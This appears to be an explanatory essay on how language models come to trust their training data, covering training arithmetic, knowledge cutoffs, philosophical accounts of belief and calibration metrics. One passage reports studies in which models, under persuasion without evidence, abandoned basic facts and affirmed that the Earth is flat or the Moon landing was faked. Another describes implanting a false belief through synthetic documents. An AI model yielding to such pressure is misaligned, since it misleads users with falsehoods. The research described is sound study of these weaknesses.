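# Eliciting, revising and auditing a language model's default trust in its training data

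## How training on text becomes reliance on it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the web, and then adapt it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its answers mostly repeat the facts in those documents and describe the world as it was when people wrote them. Default trust is this tendency to treat the claims in the training text as true, and the world it describes as current, unless something overrides them. It results from the arithmetic of training, most of which is simple enough to do by hand, and not from a rule that developers write.

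*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this tendency. The researchers trained a model to treat 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F, as the temperature for baking cakes. They used only a large set of additional documents that all took the higher figure for granted, then tested whether the model also used it in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven.

The other case involved no documents from an experimenter. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Its replies denied that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the training text ran only through 2024 and the model had no internet connection at first; it accepted the date once it could look it up.

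### Predicting the next token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Strictly, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, it picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

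Most of what a model can state about the world comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in billions of words of text. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with incomplete sentences. A model that learns to complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has picked up a fact about Virginia Woolf, and one that learns to complete "The square root of 4 is" has picked up some arithmetic. Their last example is "The professor said that", followed by "he". From enough sentences like that, a model learns to associate professors with men in the same way it learned about Woolf.

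The details of a single training step show why. For each token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p_j = exp(o_j) / Σ_k exp(o_k)

Here o_j is the logit of token j and p_j is its probability. Training then scores the prediction with the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Textbooks call that token the correct one. Jurafsky and Martin make plain that "correct" here means only that it is the next word in the training text.

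Substituting softmax into the loss gives log Σ_k exp(o_k) − o_y, where y is the token that came next. The gradient, the slope that tells the training procedure which way to adjust each number, is then very short:

∂loss/∂o_j = p_j − y_j

with y_j equal to 1 for the token in the document and 0 for all others. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes this as prediction minus observation and works it through with three logits: 2.2, 1.0 and 0.3. The same numbers will do for three words that might follow "The capital of France is".

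| | Paris | Rome | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Predicted probability | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Gradient if the document has "Paris" | −0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Gradient if the document has "Rome" | 0.69 | −0.79 | 0.10 |

Each step moves the logits against the gradient. A document with "Paris" raises the logit for Paris and lowers the other two, and a document with "Rome" does the same for Rome. The gradient, p_j − y_j, does not depend on which city is the capital. In this example, the model gave the false sentence less probability beforehand, so that sentence changes the logits more than the true one does. An equally unexpected true sentence would change them just as much.

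The equality holds at the logits but not necessarily at the weights, the adjustable numbers in which the network stores what it has learned. To reach the weights, the gradient passes back through every layer, and at each layer it picks up factors that depend on the context and on the network's current state. Two sentences with the same error at the output can therefore change the weights differently. None of these factors is a label for truth, but some could come to depend on cues that correlate with truth, such as the look of the source.

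### Seventy documents out of a hundred

Training on a single document raises the probability that the model assigns to whatever the document contains. Over many documents, these effects balance when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Dive into Deep Learning derives this from Gibbs' inequality: the average loss is never lower than the entropy of the true distribution, and equals it only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. If a blurry photo is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, the best prediction assigns those same probabilities.

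Take an invented case with text. A hundred documents answer the same question, 70 of them with A and 30 with B. If a model gives A the probability q, its average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7, where it comes to about 0.61 (in natural logarithms). Suppose now that A is true, and that a model somehow works this out and gives A a probability of 99%. Its average loss more than doubles, to 1.39, because thirty documents still say B and each of them now comes as a great surprise. On this corpus, being right and confident costs more than copying the split.

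However, 60 of the documents are encyclopedia pages and 40 are forum posts. Fifty-seven of the encyclopedia pages state A, compared with 13 of the forum posts.

| | Documents | Say A | Best prediction for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia pages | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Forum posts | 40 | 13 | 32.5% |
| Without a cue to the source | 100 | 70 | 70% |

A model that can tell encyclopedia pages from forum posts by layout or tone does best to give A a probability of 95% on an encyclopedia page and 32.5% in a forum post. Its average loss then falls from 0.61 to 0.37, so prediction strongly rewards knowing who says what. That is a different skill from judging who is right. If A were false, a mistake the encyclopedias had copied from one another, every number in the table would stay the same. To minimize its loss on forum posts, the model must also reproduce forum users' errors at the rate they make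 them.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that prediction can reward something closer to a judgement of truth if true statements tend to appear alongside true ones and false alongside false. They study a toy world in which each text makes two statements. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that cannot distinguish correct texts from random ones gives the correct second statement a probability of roughly ρ. A model that infers the type of text from the first statement can be nearly certain of the second in correct texts and spread its probability across the possible answers in random ones. When there are many possible answers, this inference reduces the average prediction loss by the binary entropy of ρ, which is one bit per prediction if half the texts are correct and about 0.08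 bits if 99% are.

It is less clear whether real text clusters like this. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in a corpus of news articles with factuality labels, two event mentions from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence, because labels of that type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the writer got it wrong. Their toy model also equates truth with frequency in training, so a myth that most documents repeat would count as true.

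### Why the answers are often right anyway

Even if training only copies frequencies, a model can be right more often than its training documents are, in good part because wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose half the documents answer a question correctly and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. The correct answer then has a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so a model that always gives its most likely answer will get this question right every time, even if it has no preference for truth.

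In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) measured whether models favour truth more than copying alone would make them. He trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of all the wrong solutions his error generator could produce. Pure copying gives exactly 50%. With random errors, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers; commercial models have billions or more). When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it got 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The more usual test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, gave 87.4% with random errors, making a modest preference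 look large.

The gap between random and consistent errors persisted in models of up to three billion parameters. They preferred the correct solution in roughly 54% to 57% of pairs when the errors were random, and in about 50% when they were consistent. When solutions following the consistent false rule outnumbered correct ones four to one, the smaller models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. With a false rule of a different design, models preferred the correct answer in 55.6% of pairs, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain why. He makes no claims about production systems, and mathematics is a special case because a correct method there predicts many answers at once. Still, the result fits the arithmetic, in which unrelated mistakes in the text do fairly little harm but the model learns a mistake that everyone shares.

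### Which voice answers

The hundred documents allow three answers to "how probable is A?", and a chatbot has to give one. Pretraining alone does not determine which, because a pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, whether that text reads like an encyclopedia or a forum.

Finetuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller and more selective set of examples, determines which speaker the model writes as. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same cross-entropy loss. Jurafsky and Martin list two later stages, one that trains the model towards responses that people prefer and one that rewards it for solving problems with a checkable answer. The resulting model writes as the assistant character, a helpful and knowledgeable persona. A system prompt, a text that the developer places before the user's words, usually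 describes this role.

For the question about A, the assistant character is one more cue to the source. If its lines read more like an encyclopedia than a forum, an answer near 95% seems more likely than one near 32.5%, though the pretraining loss doesn't guarantee this. The later training stages also add feedback that depends on whether an answer is true, which pretraining lacks. A checker that rewards correct sums gives such feedback, and so, less reliably, do people who mark down responses they know to be wrong. But these checks cover only a small part of what a model can state. Most of the rest still depends on the training text and how often claims appear in it.

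### Three kinds of default trust

The simplest kind of reliance is reliance on content, in which the model states and uses the claims in its training text. In the example, the model answers A, and uses A in tasks that depend on it, because most of the documents state A. The answer comes from stored knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights without help from the prompt. Text in a prompt doesn't change the weights, so it affects the model's output only while it is in the prompt.

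A model weights its sources if it learns more from some than from others. Suppose training continues with a new encyclopedia page and a new forum post, each making a claim about a subject the model has not seen before. If the model later repeats the encyclopedia's claim more readily than the forum's when a question names neither source, it learned more from the encyclopedia. The 95% and 32.5% figures show only that a model imitates each source in its own setting, which it could do even if it had learned equally from both.

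Reliance on training text is better described as "internalizing" it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a model treating the content of a training example as true when it answers related questions. A model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell someone who wanted to visit the tower to go to Rome. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a Wikipedia article helps predict a wide variety of other text, much more than a post on the anonymous message board 4chan does. In finetuning experiments with artificial source tags, they found that models internalized text more when its tag had proved reliable, a small but significant difference.

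In the third kind, the assumption of currency, the model assumes that the world is still as its training text describes it. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Suppose A is a head of government at the cutoff, and a later election puts someone else in office. The documents that name A as head of government may all have been accurate when they were written. Because no document in the training text reports the change, no gradient lowers the logit for A's name, and the model keeps giving it as the answer.

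The current year is the simplest example of this reliance. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users reported that this earlier model gave the year as 2024 in Google's AI Studio but gave the right date in the ordinary web app. One reply attributed the difference to the app's search tools. Models do sometimes take their training cutoff into account, however. When Slocum and colleagues asked an unmodified model about events after its cutoff, it declined to answer about half the time and gave the cutoff as its reason.

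Eliciting default trust means measuring it. To measure reliance on content, one can ask the model the question or take the probability it assigns to A. The number means little without the method that produced it, because different methods accurately give 70%, 95% and 32.5% for the same ideal predictor. To measure how the model weights sources, one has to train it on comparable claims from each source and see which it uses afterwards. Asking it which source is more reliable is not enough, because its answer may only repeat what people write about encyclopedias. To measure the assumption of currency, one asks a question whose answer changes with time, first without a date in the prompt and then with one.

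One way to revise what a model relies on is to train it further on documents that presuppose B. This may change its answer from A to B, as in the cake case, but it is then hard to tell whether the model has changed what it treats as fact or only its wording. Revising how it weights sources would require changing how much it learns from text it has yet to see, for instance by first training it on examples in which one source is repeatedly wrong. Outdated information is often easier to deal with, since a date in the prompt or a search tool may be enough, whereas training on newer text only moves the cutoff to a later date.

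An audit examines where the model's trust came from and whether it was warranted. For the answer A, an auditor traces the answer back to the documents that produced it, and may find that the 57 encyclopedia pages were all copied from one original. For the weighting of sources, the auditor compares the text the model learned most from with the text that was accurate. To check whether the model's answers are current, the auditor looks through what it states as present fact for claims that have stopped being true since the training cutoff.

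## What it would take for that reliance to be a belief

The reliability claim is the claim that what a language model's training text says is mostly true and current. A model could believe many things it learned from that text, such as that Paris is the capital of France, without having any attitude to the reliability claim. In the same way, a person can learn a thousand facts from an old atlas without ever forming an opinion about the atlas.

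To believe that its training data is accurate and up to date, a model would have to represent itself as something that learned from text. A high opinion of encyclopedias would not be enough. Accuracy and being up to date are separate parts of the belief, since text that was accurate when written can become outdated. The belief is also a generalization, so a model could hold it and still reject many things the text says.

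The model could believe the claim without putting it into words. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude of regarding something as true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this needn't involve actively reflecting on it. Most people, for example, believe that they have heads but rarely think about it. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for someone or something to regard a claim as true.

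### Four criteria for an internal representation

One option is to look inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of finding out what people believe, such as offering them bets, work poorly on a system that can't receive a payout, but that researchers can read and edit every number in it. They therefore propose four criteria for when an internal representation of truth counts as belief-like, namely accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of these to a greater or lesser degree.

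Accuracy means that what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true on questions whose answers they would expect the model to know. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer this to asking whether the model's beliefs are reasonable, because truth is easier to check and true beliefs would help explain why models perform well. Neither reason applies easily to the reliability claim. Nobody knows what share of a web-sized corpus is true, and a single proposition provides only one test of accuracy. A tester could split the claim into smaller ones about sources such as chemistry textbooks or celebrity gossip sites, and check samples from each by hand. But true beliefs about reliability would probably not help a model much in predicting text.

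Under the coherence criterion, a model that is confident that Paris is in France should give a low probability to "Paris is not in France", and rewording a sentence should not change its probability. The representation should also extend to combinations of sentences. The model's other credences (the probabilities it gives to statements, read here by decoding them from its activations) also constrain how confident it should be in the reliability claim. Suppose a model gives the claims it has learned an average credence of 95%. It should then expect 5% of them to be false. If it also gave more than a 10% chance to at least half of them being false, it would have to expect more than 10% × 50% = 5% to be false, which is a contradiction. So a coherent model must be at least 90% confident that more than half of these claims are true, even if the errors are correlated.

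That step from many small beliefs to the large one works only if the model can pick out the claims as a set, and the set is the right one. The claims a model accepts are not the same as the claims in its training text. In the earlier case of a hundred documents, 70 say A and 30 say B. If a model is 95% confident in A, and B is the only alternative, it should expect just 68 of the documents to be right.

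Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, but the model can trust its training text more on some subjects than on others. It might rate chemistry textbooks highly and gossip sites poorly, as long as the same decoder reads both ratings. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence against uniformity even for simple facts, because other researchers found that truth seemed to lie along different directions in a model's activations for affirmative and negated statements about cities. A decoder built on such facts would have to generalize further to work on statements about the text itself.

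The most important criterion here is that the model uses the representation when it works out what to write, since an unused representation could meet the other criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a prompt that asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and if the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. If the model believes its training data is reliable, the same intervention on that belief should have much wider effects. The model should become less sure about history and chemistry, and more likely to search or to ask what year it is. If only its answer to "Is your training data reliable?" changed, the researchers would have found a learned answer rather than a belief.

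### Truth as the standard

A representation could meet all four criteria and still not be a belief on another account. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) compare believing with imagining. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not, because truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Hofweber and colleagues argue that pretraining sets a different standard for a network's internal states, which is to fit the data. A network might build a model of the world because that helps it predict text, but if a simpler, false model predicted the text better, using it would not be a mistake by that standard.

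Hofweber and colleagues allow that some language models may have beliefs. Human feedback can reward truthful answers, a camera can make a model's states responsive to its surroundings, and developers can choose pretraining text because it is true. That choice has to be deliberate, because text that happens to be true doesn't give a model's states the function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues also admit that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which ties the model less closely to the truth.

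Raters can mark down a wrong capital city, but hardly anyone rewards a model for correctly estimating how much of its training text is true. Finetuning might therefore turn reliance on "Paris" into a belief but set no standard of correctness for the reliability claim. The account has an awkward consequence, though, because two networks with identical weights would differ in whether they had beliefs if the developers of one had chosen true text on purpose and the developers of the other had been lucky.

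### The argument from behaviour

Many philosophers would avoid that consequence by looking only at what a system does or tends to do. In Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, we predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) groups Dennett with Donald Davidson as an interpretationist, someone who thinks that having beliefs is simply behaving in a way that can be interpreted as rational given those beliefs.

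*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) holds that a believer has not only behavioural dispositions but also cognitive and conscious ones, such as a readiness to draw conclusions or to feel surprise. *Why Beliefs Are Not Dispositional Stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) explains that, on this account, to believe something is to match a typical profile more or less closely, which leaves room for in-between cases. Schwitzgebel has proposed a reduced notion for language models, "belief*", which *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes as keeping the behavioural and cognitive dispositions and dropping the conscious ones.

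The least demanding definition of belief comes from researchers who work on synthetic document finetuning, the further training on machine-written documents that produced the cake case. They say a model believes a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with that claim. Under this definition, the argument that the reliance is a belief is short.

1. A system that acts across a wide range of contexts as though p were true believes p.
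2. Language models act across a wide range of contexts as though what their training text says is mostly true and current.
3. So language models believe that what their training text says is mostly true and current.

The best support for treating any of a model's behaviour this way comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and pairs of conditions in social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 outputs, including stated probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tested whether one hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

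logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(z) is log(z / (1 − z)) and each type of question has its own a and b. The formula leaves little room for cheating. As z rises, the chance of a "yes" can only move in one direction, with a tipping point that a and b fix.

Smolin and Wilder could predict the most capable models' decisions well from their stated probabilities alone, and could also predict the probabilities from the decisions. Their predictions ordered a model's outputs correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference. So a capable model's behaviour can have the structure that interpretationists look for. However, every belief in the study was about a case described in the prompt, so the study did not test the reliability claim.

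One objection is that acting as though p is too weak a test for belief, since a model told to pretend that honey spoils within a week will also act as though it does. The usual reply is that pretence ends when the situation that calls for it ends. An actor who plays a doctor stops giving medical advice when the play is over, but the model in the cake case used 450°F when nobody had told it to pretend. How widely an implanted claim affects behaviour without such an instruction is part of what researchers call belief depth.

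The step from behaviour to the reliability claim is harder to defend. A model that gives the right capitals for France, Australia and Peru acts as though its training text were true, but it also acts as though each of those three claims were true, with no view about the text. Ordinary questions and answers cannot distinguish these descriptions. An interpretationist can reply that attributing the general belief is justified if it helps predict something extra, and it does help predict what the model will do when it learns of a reason to doubt the text. The argument therefore needs evidence from such cases, not just a long record of correct answers.

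Models also differ in how much they trust their training data. Slocum and colleagues' unmodified model sometimes cited its cutoff, while Gemini 3 insisted on the wrong year. Schwitzgebel's category of in-between belief seems to fit this better than a plain yes or no.

### The argument from evidence

Behaving as though p might still fall short of believing it if nothing could change the system's mind. The argument against belief starts there.

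1. A state is a belief that p only if the system can revise it in response to evidence against p.
2. A model's reliance on its training text comes from a learning process that responds to what the text says, whether or not it is true.
3. A system cannot revise a state in response to evidence if the state comes from such a process.
4. So a model's reliance on its training text is not a belief.

*If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (Helton 2020) defends the first step. Someone who believes p but has strong, undefeated evidence against it rationally ought to revise the belief. If she ought to revise it, she can do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has. A state she could never revise must therefore be something other than a belief, such as a supposition or a pretence. Helton accepts that, on this view, some states that people sincerely endorse,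 act on and reason from are not beliefs.

Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, reaches a similar condition by asking what the concept of belief is for. Flores argues that part of its purpose is to pick out the attitudes that people can change in one another by offering evidence, and answers the objection that the concept exists to predict behaviour by noting that desires predict behaviour too. The condition requires only a capacity to respond to evidence, which distraction, social pressure or a wish to go on believing can mask. A single accidental change of mind wouldn't show this capacity, and giving in to bullying isn't a response to evidence.

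The third step is the weak one. Helton's condition concerns how people revise beliefs and leaves open how they form them. She allows that people may begin by believing everything that comes to mind. A belief can therefore come from a process that is insensitive to truth, provided the believer can correct it later. Training on text may well be such a process, but that doesn't rule out that the model's reliance on its training data is a belief.

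Arguably, training on text is also already a response to evidence. A document that says Paris is the capital of France is evidence that it is, since people who write about capitals usually know. But a good judge of evidence would discount a document on learning that its author was a liar. Experiments can test whether training does anything similar when a document carries a warning about its source.

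After training, revision can happen within a conversation. Gemini 3 accepted that the year was 2025 once it could look it up, which seems to be a response to good evidence. But its weights didn't change, and in a new conversation without a search tool it could deny the date again. Helton's condition may hold if the belief belongs to whatever took part in the conversation, but if it belongs to the network, it is hard to say that anything revised it. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how consistent a model's beliefs would need to be over time, and the argument against belief depends on the answer.

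### Trust as a rule or a hinge

Both arguments treat the reliability claim as something a model would accept or reject. Perhaps trust is instead a way of inferring one thing from another. Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) gives the classic reason for thinking so. The Tortoise grants that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but will not conclude that the sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds a premise, that if the first two are true the conclusion must be. The Tortoise grants that too but still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs yet another premise, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without adding another premise.

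The same holds for the step from "the text says Paris" to "Paris". If we add the premise "what the text says is mostly true", the reasoner still has to apply it. On this view, default trust is taking the step from what the text says to the conclusion, and a model doesn't need to believe that the text is reliable to do so, just as Achilles doesn't need an endless list of premises to draw his conclusion.

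In the late notes published as *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some certainties to the hinges of a door, because they stay fixed so that inquiry can proceed. He remarked that he generally took what geography textbooks say to be true, and that any evidence he had for this rested on the same picture of the world. A child who hears that someone climbed a mountain long ago takes in with the story, without being taught it separately, that the mountain existed then. Crispin Wright later argued that people can be entitled to trust such presuppositions without evidence if they have no good reason to doubt them and any attempt to justify them would rest on others no more secure. He distinguished this trust from belief.

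The philosophy of testimony, which studies what justifies believing what others say, has a similar divide. David Hume held that people trust testimony because they have found from experience that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid held that people have a natural tendency to believe what others tell them. He argued that this tendency doesn't come from experience, since it is strongest in childhood, when people have the least. C. A. J. Coady later objected to Hume that nobody has checked more than a small fraction of what they accept, and that most of the experience Hume relied on is itself other people's testimony.

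A model that has only ever had text can compare reports with other reports but never with the facts, so it cannot justify its trust in the way Hume describes. Reid's account fits better, with training in place of the natural tendency to believe what people tell us. But Reid thought that children learn to limit their trust once people deceive them.

Carroll's regress shows that some step must work without a premise, but not that this step does. A rule of inference is also hard to apply to language models, because the rule takes "the text says p" and delivers "p", and a trained model usually keeps no separate record that the text said p. If anything follows the rule, it is the training procedure. Wright's entitlement looks weak for currency in particular, because there is good reason to doubt that the text is current. Developers release models after their cutoffs, and people go on using them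 for months or years.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for hinges experimentally. Their test draws on Wittgenstein and on W. V. Quine, who held that beliefs form a web in which some are central because many others depend on them. They tried to get sixteen models to give up five claims, ranging from 2 + 2 = 4 to the claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain, without giving any evidence against them. They appealed to friendship, general scepticism and the models' own earlier concessions. For every claim, a model gave way in at least one conversation, although some newer models held out longer.

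These are claims found in the training data, but two of the routes targeted the models' general trust in that data. In one, the researchers got a model to concede that its convictions were only statistical products of its training data, and it then called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landing was faked. In another, they attacked the models' reliance on scientific sources they couldn't check, and some models ended up affirming that the Earth is flat. If models give up particular claims once they lose their general trust in the data, that trust looks more like a premise than a hinge. But an appeal to friendship also overturned the claim about Madrid, so the models may simply have been agreeing with a persistent user. Sokol and colleagues report selected conversations rather than success rates, and they make no claim about what happened inside the models.

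### Who would hold the belief

The assistant character gave way in those conversations. The network behind it can also write as a flat-Earther or a forum user, with different probabilities for the same claim in each voice, so it is hard to see which of these would be the network's own opinion. The assistant, by contrast, has fairly steady habits, answers for what it says, and comes from the finetuning that, for Hofweber and colleagues, can make truth a standard. If anything believes the reliability claim, the assistant is the natural candidate.

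Ward and colleagues treat coherent belief as a character trait, which a model has to the extent that it consistently shows the same pattern of behaviour. One of their tests is whether a model that agrees that birds have wings, and that a blackbird is a bird, also agrees that blackbirds have wings. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities that belong to a single conversation thread.

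The two versions of Gemini's date show why it matters how we count characters. The assistant might look up the year in one conversation but not in another. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare two ways of describing this. On the instance-persona view, the assistant in each conversation is a separate candidate for a mind, so two minds disagree about the year. On the model-persona view, there is one mind with many branches, and they think it is no stranger for branches to disagree than for a person to believe different things at different times. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary and do not claim to have settled the question.

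Smolin and Wilder offer a way to measure some of this. They let a model reason for a while, split the conversation into several copies and compared the beliefs they inferred from each. Beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute them to the single conversation rather than to the model.

A critic can point out that the assistant did not itself learn the facts it uses. They are in the network's weights, and the forum user draws on them too. If every character the network writes assumes that it is still 2024, the assumption seems to belong to the network. The view that beliefs belong to characters is most convincing where the characters differ in what they assume.

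### A thermometer, a child and an adult

Three simpler cases test these four views. A thermometer shows the right temperature only if its mercury expands evenly. A credulous child accepts whatever her parents tell her. An adult has used reference books all her life, and someone now asks her for the first time whether they are usually right. In each case, does anyone believe that the source is reliable?

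| | Thermometer | Credulous child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting as though p is believing p | No, if the behaviour has to be varied | Yes | Yes, even before the question |
| A belief must answer to evidence | No | Only if she could learn to doubt them | Yes, if errors would lower her trust |
| Trust is a rule or hinge | No, only its maker assumes it | No, she just trusts them | Perhaps only once she answers |
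| The character believes | No character | No gap between character and child | No gap between character and adult |

The thermometer is a problem for the thinnest definition because it always behaves in accordance with the claim that mercury expands evenly. To exclude it, a defender of the behavioural argument has to insist that the behaviour hold across a wide range of contexts, or add, as Dennett would, that physics already predicts everything the thermometer does. The second reply is less useful for excluding language models, since nobody can work out a model's answer from its weights in their head.

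The difference between believing a claim in the data and believing a claim about the data is clearest in the child's case. She believes that there is a lake behind the hill because her father said so. It is much less clear that she believes her father is reliable, since she may not have had that thought. On a behavioural account she has that belief anyway, and some people will object that she doesn't.

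Philosophers distinguish a belief that someone already has but isn't thinking about from a readiness to form one when asked. An adult who says that reference books are usually right is probably reporting a belief she already had, because for years she has looked things up and acted on what she found. We can't assume the same of a model that gives this answer, because the answer may come from the many people who have written the same thing.

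The problem remains when the answer is turned into a number. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in p by asking the model whether p is true, then dividing the probability that it assents by the combined probability that it assents or dissents. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, and evasions make up the rest, the credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. This method produces a number for nearly any proposition, including ones that played no part in anything the model did before it was asked.

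### Telling the views apart

Researchers could separate these views by changing the model's information about its training text and then testing it on something else. For example, they could show a model convincing records that someone tampered with the chemistry pages in its training data. They would then give it chemistry tasks that don't mention the tampering and count how often it looks things up instead of relying on stored knowledge. They would repeat the experiment on another copy of the model, using records of tampering across all of its training text.

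| | Tampering with chemistry pages | Tampering with all the text |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the reliability claim | Relies less on its chemistry | Relies less on everything |
| Trust is a hinge | Relies less on its chemistry | Voices doubt, but carries on much as before |
| Has only separate beliefs about the world | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |

A model that starts to hedge on history after a warning about chemistry would fit none of the rows, and would suggest that the warning had only changed the model's tone. The search tool matters too because, without it, a model that believed the warning might still rely on its training data for lack of another source.

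The researchers could test whether the trust responds to evidence by replacing the records with a user who offers no proof but keeps insisting, as a friend, that the text is bad. If insistence changes the trust as much as the records do, Flores would not count either change as a sign of belief. Training the model further on documents about the tampering, instead of putting the records in the prompt, would show whether the weights can also register the evidence.

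Testing the character view requires the same experiment with different speakers. After the assistant has seen the records, the researchers have the network continue a chemistry forum thread or write a textbook page in the same context. If only the assistant becomes more careful, the trust was the assistant's, but if the forum user and the textbook author do too, it belonged to something the characters share.

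## What a model's measured and stated confidence shows

Researchers estimate a model's credence in an answer in four main ways, which can give different numbers for the same model and question. On a multiple-choice question, the whole answer is one letter, so they can read the token probabilities for A, B, C and D directly. This is harder with free text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and it isn't clear how to combine the token probabilities. Companies that sell access to their models also often withhold these probabilities.

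Repeated sampling avoids both problems. Researchers ask the same question many times with some randomness in token choice, group the replies by meaning and count them. If 21 of 30 replies name Paris, the credence in that answer is 70%.

Researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability it assigns to "true". They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer, which works with any model. But that percentage is generated text, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that it may reflect learned rhetoric instead of internal uncertainty.

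### Scoring the numbers

To score any of these credences, researchers need questions with an answer key. Let p_i be the model's confidence in answer i, and let y_i be 1 if the key marks the answer right and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the mean squared difference over n answers:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bins by confidence, such as 60–70% and 70–80%. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each by its number of answers, n_b:

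ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |mean confidence in b − accuracy in b|

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but a low ECE can be misleading. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can achieve an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy. If it gets 70% of answers right and always states 70%, its confidence can't be used to find the wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a model with confidence near 100% on its right answers and near 0% on its wrong ones would score close to zero. Researchers often also report AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

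### Calibration before and after finetuning

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. Results were also encouraging when models rated their own proposed answers. Models trained to predict whether they would know an answer were poorly calibrated in those predictions on new kinds of task.

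Training after pretraining can make a model's probabilities match its accuracy less closely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was weaker after reinforcement learning.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why pretraining produces calibration. Suppose that when 70% of a model's samples agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its prediction loss by taking some probability away from the majority answer on all such questions, and pretraining should find an improvement that easy. But the network can make this change only if it can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

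In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Finetuned models were not. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step weren't either, presumably because they couldn't predict what answer their reasoning would reach.

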